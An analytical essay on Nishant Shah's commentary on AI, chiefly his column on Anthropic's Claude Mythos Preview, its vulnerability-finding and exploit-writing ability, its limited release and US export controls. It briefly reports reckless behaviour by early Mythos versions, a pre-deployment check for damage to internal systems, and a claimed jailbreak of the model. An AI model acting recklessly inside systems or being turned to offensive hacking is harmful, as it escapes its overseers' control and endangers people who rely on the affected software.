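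The same month, in the journal article on ChatGPT, Shah objected to an open letter in which well-known technologists, including Musk, had called for a pause in developing generative AI. Shah thought the letter made AI seem unprecedented and unknowable. He pointed out that the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard was already worried in 1979 about what computers would do to knowledge and storytelling. He also contrasted two early designs for a computer. John von Neumann's kept the original instructions fixed so that people could check later results against them, while Alan Turing's put instructions in erasable memory so that the machine could change them. Shah sees ChatGPT, which seems to become whatever the user asks for, as the fulfilment of Turing's idea.

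The history helps counter panic, but Shah's account of ChatGPT is less reliable. He writes that it merely re-sequences existing utterances by probability and that there is "no possibility of it expressing a lack of knowledge". ChatGPT could already say that it did not know something, although it often gave a confident wrong answer instead. The re-sequencing description also fits later models poorly, because they have solved problems whose answers nobody had written down. Shah is also inconsistent, insisting in the article that ChatGPT is "in no way a sapient technology form" but referring to "sapient technologies" in the newspaper piece of the same month.

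Shah also did not hold firmly to the view that generative AI is old. The article ends by describing a rupture in what counts as a narrative. That July he taught media students at the Salzburg Academy. Jura's *Generative AI and the Anxiety of Change* reports that he compared generative AI with the rise of Google, but called its pace unprecedented and recommended caution, "even fear". He told the students that a search engine offers several sources, while a chatbot tends to give one answer and may hide the rest. He also said that companies had used AI for years and that young people could influence how developers build it. This position is more balanced than the article's, because a technology can have a long history and still cause new trouble.

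### What would count as another AI?

QOSHE, a site that collects newspaper columns, lists a piece from 1 January 2025 under Shah's name. It is a forecast of a year of hope in technology, "with some caveats". The subject fits Shah, but the site is unreliable about authorship, since it also credits him with pieces on drug tariffs and bean dishes. His column of 5 January 2026 was less hopeful. The Berkman Klein Center describes it as a challenge "in lieu of digital hope".

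According to the line under the column's headline, the AI on offer is "merely one expression" of the technology, "shaped by extractive, profit-driven oligarchies". Newspaper editors often write such lines, so the wording may not be Shah's. Shah himself closes by urging people to imagine "other AIs" and to hold "governments, corporations, civil societies, universities, and ourselves" responsible for making them possible. In 2018 he had asked one government for one document, but with this many parties responsible, it is hard to say who has failed if nothing happens.

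The inevitability claim is that AI had to develop as it has and that society can't change its course now. Shah's appeal requires only the second part to be false. Even if competition was always going to produce large chatbots owned by a few companies, society could still change how those companies run them, just as governments required seat belts long after the car had taken its basic form. It's also possible that AI could once have developed differently but that changing it now would be impractical.

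The term "other AIs" also needs a definition, because otherwise it would include any new chatbot. A reasonable test is whether the people a system affects have more say over its data, its purpose and whether to use it.

In an interview published by the AI Now Institute before India's 2026 AI summit, the journalist Karen Hao describes a project that passes this test. Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori radio station in New Zealand, had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, a language that colonial policies had nearly wiped out, but too few fluent speakers with time to transcribe them for learners. So it built a speech recognition tool, consulting the community throughout about whether people wanted it and what it should do, and refused to give the recordings to large technology companies. Hao also points to Masakhane, which works on AI for African languages, and to Climate Change AI, a non-profit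 that documents small models for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid or cutting a building's energy use.

Hao concludes that countries other than the United States and China should stop trying to copy Silicon Valley and start from their own problems. The examples prove that such systems can exist, and many are older than ChatGPT. The interview gives no figures on how well they work or how many people use them.

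Indian model-building is a less certain candidate. Open's *National Intelligence* reports that Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up, is trying to build a model that works better than foreign ones for Indian uses such as translation, the courts and health. Its co-founder Vivek Raghavan makes an argument much like Hao's. In Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), he recalls that colonial India exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth, and says the country now exports data and imports intelligence. But Indian ownership would not by itself give Indians more say. Raghavan earlier worked on Aadhaar's biometric system, which was Indian and publicly owned but, in Shah's view, imposed on the people it was supposed to describe. Open also describes a scheme for "unlocking" India's "continental datasets", and Hao warns that calling poorer countries "data rich"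 invites others to extract the data.

### The cost of the most capable systems

One objection is that small systems cannot replace the most capable ones, which need money and computing power that few have. The IndiaAI Mission pays for computing power and, according to The India Forum, is also investing in models for local languages. It began with about $1.3 billion over five years. Each of the largest American technology companies now spends more than that in a month, mainly on data centres. A small model that does one job well may also lose its advantage when a general model learns to do the same job.

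People have hoped before that technical progress would spread power more widely. In January 2018, the Carnegie Endowment (2018) discussed AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself instead of studying human games. The Endowment suggested that if AI needed less data, research might become less concentrated in a handful of large companies. But this kind of training still takes a great deal of computing power, and those same companies had the most.

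Hao answers that most countries don't need to enter this race, because a radio archive or a power grid doesn't require a general chatbot. This argument works for many public services, but less well for areas such as cybersecurity, where a rival's stronger system could do harm. Groups with little money can also adapt a large model that its developer has released for free, but then they have to accept the developer's earlier choices about data and training.

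A better reply is that the cost of AI limits who can build the largest systems but doesn't determine how those systems must behave. Expensive chips don't force a company to train on people's work without asking or to keep its test results secret. Railways and power grids are expensive too, and governments regulate or own them. On this view, "other AIs" include existing systems under different rules, which makes Shah's hope more realistic but less dependent on imagination. India would need binding rules, or at least a government that refused to buy systems that fail on dark skin. In 2024, one of the activists Mohanty and Sahu interviewed had asked for something similar, a review of public procurement guidelines.

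## Claude Mythos and the limits of regulation

Procurement rules don't help when a seller refuses to supply the system. India faced this problem in April 2026, when Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model is general-purpose but unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, programs that use those flaws to attack. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

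Defenders and attackers can use the same skill, and Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably tell them apart, so it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to fix as much as they could before other companies built similar models.

The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, complained in *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* that the group was entirely American, although many of its members run technical centres in India. NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's trade body, asked Anthropic to include Indian firms. Banks were also worried, and a news report carried by the security company Indusface describes plans to stress-test both the software that links bank branches and the network behind India's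 main payment systems. A flaw in that network could affect many banks at once.

Some people in India did not want access to Mythos. In *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, published in The Indian Express, Prakash (2026) argued that relying on proprietary models for national security was "an unacceptable supply-chain risk". He thought India might be safer with more open-source resources.

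### Shah's column of 1 May

Two days later the newspaper published a column by Shah that the Berkman Klein Center calls *Message from Claude Mythos*. The same column appears as The Indian Express' *iMessage from Claude Mythos* (2026), whose headline continues "It’s too late for regulation, AI needs slowing down". The Chinese University of Hong Kong posted an extract from The Indian Express' *Now, only damage control is possible* (2026) without naming an author. This is almost certainly the same column, because the date, newspaper and subject match and Shah works at the university.

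Shah begins with the early dream of a digital commons, which rested on three sides:

- People built and maintained the infrastructure.
- The public used it, adapted it and argued over it.
- Governments were supposed to regulate it and hold it to account.

Shah acknowledges that the commons was never free of private power. One of his examples is the QR code, which the public could use even though it was patented. He argues that large language models have unsettled all three sides, because companies build them from public data, labour and infrastructure and then negotiate in private how the models are governed.

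The first group's experience supports his argument. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers, already short of time, asked Anthropic to slow down. The number patched is low partly because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Still, Anthropic had given open-source security groups $4 million in cash, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using its own model.

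The phrase "behind closed doors" needs qualifying, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) runs to more than 240 pages and describes reckless behaviour by early versions of Mythos as well as test results. Few companies publish so much about a product they aren't selling to the public. But a company can disclose this much about a model and still decide alone what to do with it.

### Propositions and tools

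Shah writes that technologies are "propositions" that imagine a world and then make it "available, profitable, and inevitable". Anthropic, by contrast, takes roughly the view that Mythos's effects depend on who uses it, which is what people usually mean when they call a technology a tool. It considers Mythos's abilities dangerous in the wrong hands and invaluable for repairing software.

In the case of Mythos, anyone who runs important software would need a similar model to check it, because attackers will have one too. Anthropic, which sells such tools, predicts in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced ones. Once the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they put into Mythos and $125 for every million it produced. A hospital that never wanted AI may have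 to buy some anyway, an effect the tool view tends to miss.

Shah's word "inevitable" goes further than this, because people can reject a proposition. Regulators helped stop Facebook's Libra, which also came with an imagined world.

### Can a model be dangerous before anyone releases it?

Shah writes that technologies "can be dangerous in their very existence" and calls Mythos the "nuclear version of generative AI". He means that its existence changes who is secure, who is vulnerable and whom people can trust, not that it will destroy the world tomorrow.

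Anthropic's own precautions partly support him. Before giving staff wide access to an early version on 24 February, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, which it had never done before. A model can also leak, as an expert named Linganna points out in The Week's *Mythos* (2026). And once a company announces what its model can do, rivals know that those capabilities are achievable.

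But staff use is already a form of deployment, and a leaked model does harm when somebody runs it. Shah is right that the danger starts well before public release. This is a weaker claim than saying that a model is dangerous just by existing, but it is enough to justify oversight while a company is still building the model.

The danger Mythos posed depends on how far it had advanced beyond earlier models. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) repeats a figure of 181 usable attacks on the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed two in several hundred attempts. However, Anthropic explains that the test left out the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection that real attackers must get past. Almost every successful run also used the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. When the testers removed those bugs, Mythos still beat the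 older models. In all, it could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* also criticized the claim of "thousands" of serious flaws, pointing out that Anthropic had extrapolated it from 198 manual reviews. By late May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. Anthropic reports that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical.

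Anthropic's system card places Mythos above the earlier trend on the company's overall measure of ability, though with large error bars. By June the company was describing the model as the continuation of a long-term trend. The nuclear comparison fits such an advance poorly, because the atomic bomb was a sharp break with earlier weapons. Mythos can also help patch the software it threatens, while a nuclear weapon can't repair cities. The comparison can also be used politically to argue for leaving such models with a few companies and their governments.

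### Did rivals follow without restraint?

Shah predicted that others "will get there and not perform this limited restraint". OpenAI had already revealed a similar model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a week after the Mythos announcement, according to Open Magazine's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*. But OpenAI also limited the release, so the first major rival did show restraint.

Shah may be right about later models. Anthropic expected many companies to have such models within six to twelve months of June 2026, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards. Linganna was more worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify in private. This complicates Prakash's case, because nobody can stop criminals from using a model that no foreign government can take away from India.

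Shah's next sentence, "Once a capacity exists, it becomes normalised, and we adapt to it", has held up better, because by November this level of ability was part of an ordinary product cycle. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In September it launched new versions of Fable and Mythos with lower prices and fewer restrictions, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs* (2026). It launched another pair in November, before its expected stock market listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

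Anthropic did keep some controls. In October it set up three tiers of access for security professionals, who have to apply. In his sentence, Shah does not distinguish between getting used to a capability with such controls and without them.

### Regulation as a last resort

According to the summary line on Shah's column, AI companies have made regulation a last resort when it should have been the "first line of defence". A footnote in the system card is good evidence for this, because Anthropic explains there that its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold Mythos. The company had talked to American officials, but the announcement mentions no law or regulator that required the limits. The public depended on Anthropic's judgement, and different managers could have decided otherwise.

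Shah aptly compares Mythos to a watchman who looks for cracks in a wall, where the wall's safety depends on the watchman taking an ethical position. He adds that Mythos has no ethics and that Anthropic has some, but not enough to stop even a limited release. This criticism is unfair, because keeping the model entirely private would have left thousands of flaws unfixed. He is more justified in doubting that a company's ethics can replace outside rules. The system card says that partners may use Mythos only for defence. Yet according to Singapore Law Watch's *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break*, the Financial Times was reporting by June that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency to use Mythos for offensive operations.

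Shah puts too much of the blame on companies. Governments also chose to wait, and India's own AI guidelines are not binding.

The "slowing down" in the headline may be an editor's phrase. If it is Shah's remedy, somebody would have to make every company slow down together, which would require the regulation that the headline calls too late. According to the commentary on Singapore Law Watch, a collective slowdown is impossible because companies and states are competing too hard. Proposing one would also be a change for Shah, who in 2024 criticised the way technologists called for a pause.

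### Which governments lost power?

Shah also wrote that Mythos signals "the shrinking power that governments have in national and global regulation". The US government tested that claim six weeks later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the full successor to the Preview. According to Chowdhury's *Mythos Blocked* (2026), the trigger was a claimed jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Drishtikone's blog post *Mythos Storm and the Coming Convergence Vector* says that, by some accounts, the company had about ninety minutes to comply. Both models returned on 1 July.

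This refutes Shah's claim as a statement about governments in general. One government switched off a leading company's best products worldwide in an afternoon, using a power it already had. The Core's *The Mythos Factor* had pointed out this power by comparing AI models with the advanced chips whose export Washington restricts.

The claim looks much stronger in India's case. Chowdhury notes that the country had only just gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and lost it because of a decision in which it had no part. Prakash's warning about supply chains had come true within seven weeks. Indian officials could ask Anthropic for access, but Anthropic could not promise to keep providing it. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, had described the "differential architecture of access" that Anthropic's consortium created. The order added a second restriction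 on access, which Washington controlled.

The power to stop a product is also different from the oversight Shah wanted. The order came three days after Anthropic had released Fable 5, so even the American government was reacting after the fact. It has since begun to intervene earlier. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the government was in practice licensing advanced models. OpenAI had at first limited its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. That is closer to a first line of defence, but people in India have no vote on how the American government uses this power.

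### If other AIs are possible, why will rivals follow?

In January, Shah wrote that "other AIs" were possible, but in May he seemed certain that rivals would copy Anthropic. The two columns seem to contradict each other on whether the future is still open.

Shah's May and January columns are consistent if companies and markets produce the inevitability he describes. His wording allows this, because he writes that technologies *make* their worlds inevitable, which implies that those worlds were not inevitable at first. Rivals copy Anthropic because investors and customers reward them for it, and different rules could change the rewards. On this reading, Shah forecasts in the May column what companies will do under present conditions, and in the January column he asks people to change those conditions. This differs from the belief that innovations are unstoppable once people start working on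 them, which a scholar of applied ethics criticises in ThePrint.

The reconciliation removes the contradiction, but it only partly explains Mythos. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. A public laboratory with no shareholders would probably get the same ability if it built a model that was equally good at coding. States also want such models for their own reasons, as the report about the National Security Agency suggests, so changing the market would not end the demand. A small system like the Māori speech tool avoids the problem because it can't program, but building it doesn't stop others from building a model like Mythos.

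So Shah can consistently hold that the AI industry could be different, but he has less reason to think that a different industry would have avoided this danger. Much else was still undecided in May, including who would get access, who would pay for the patching and what a company would have to prove before a release. "Only damage control" is too bleak a description of those choices, and Shah does not seem to have remained that pessimistic. In July, Shah and Ganesh (2026) wrote again about "building worlds" in *What Toy Story 5 tells us about our world*, this time worlds in which intelligent systems leave children room for independence and imagination.
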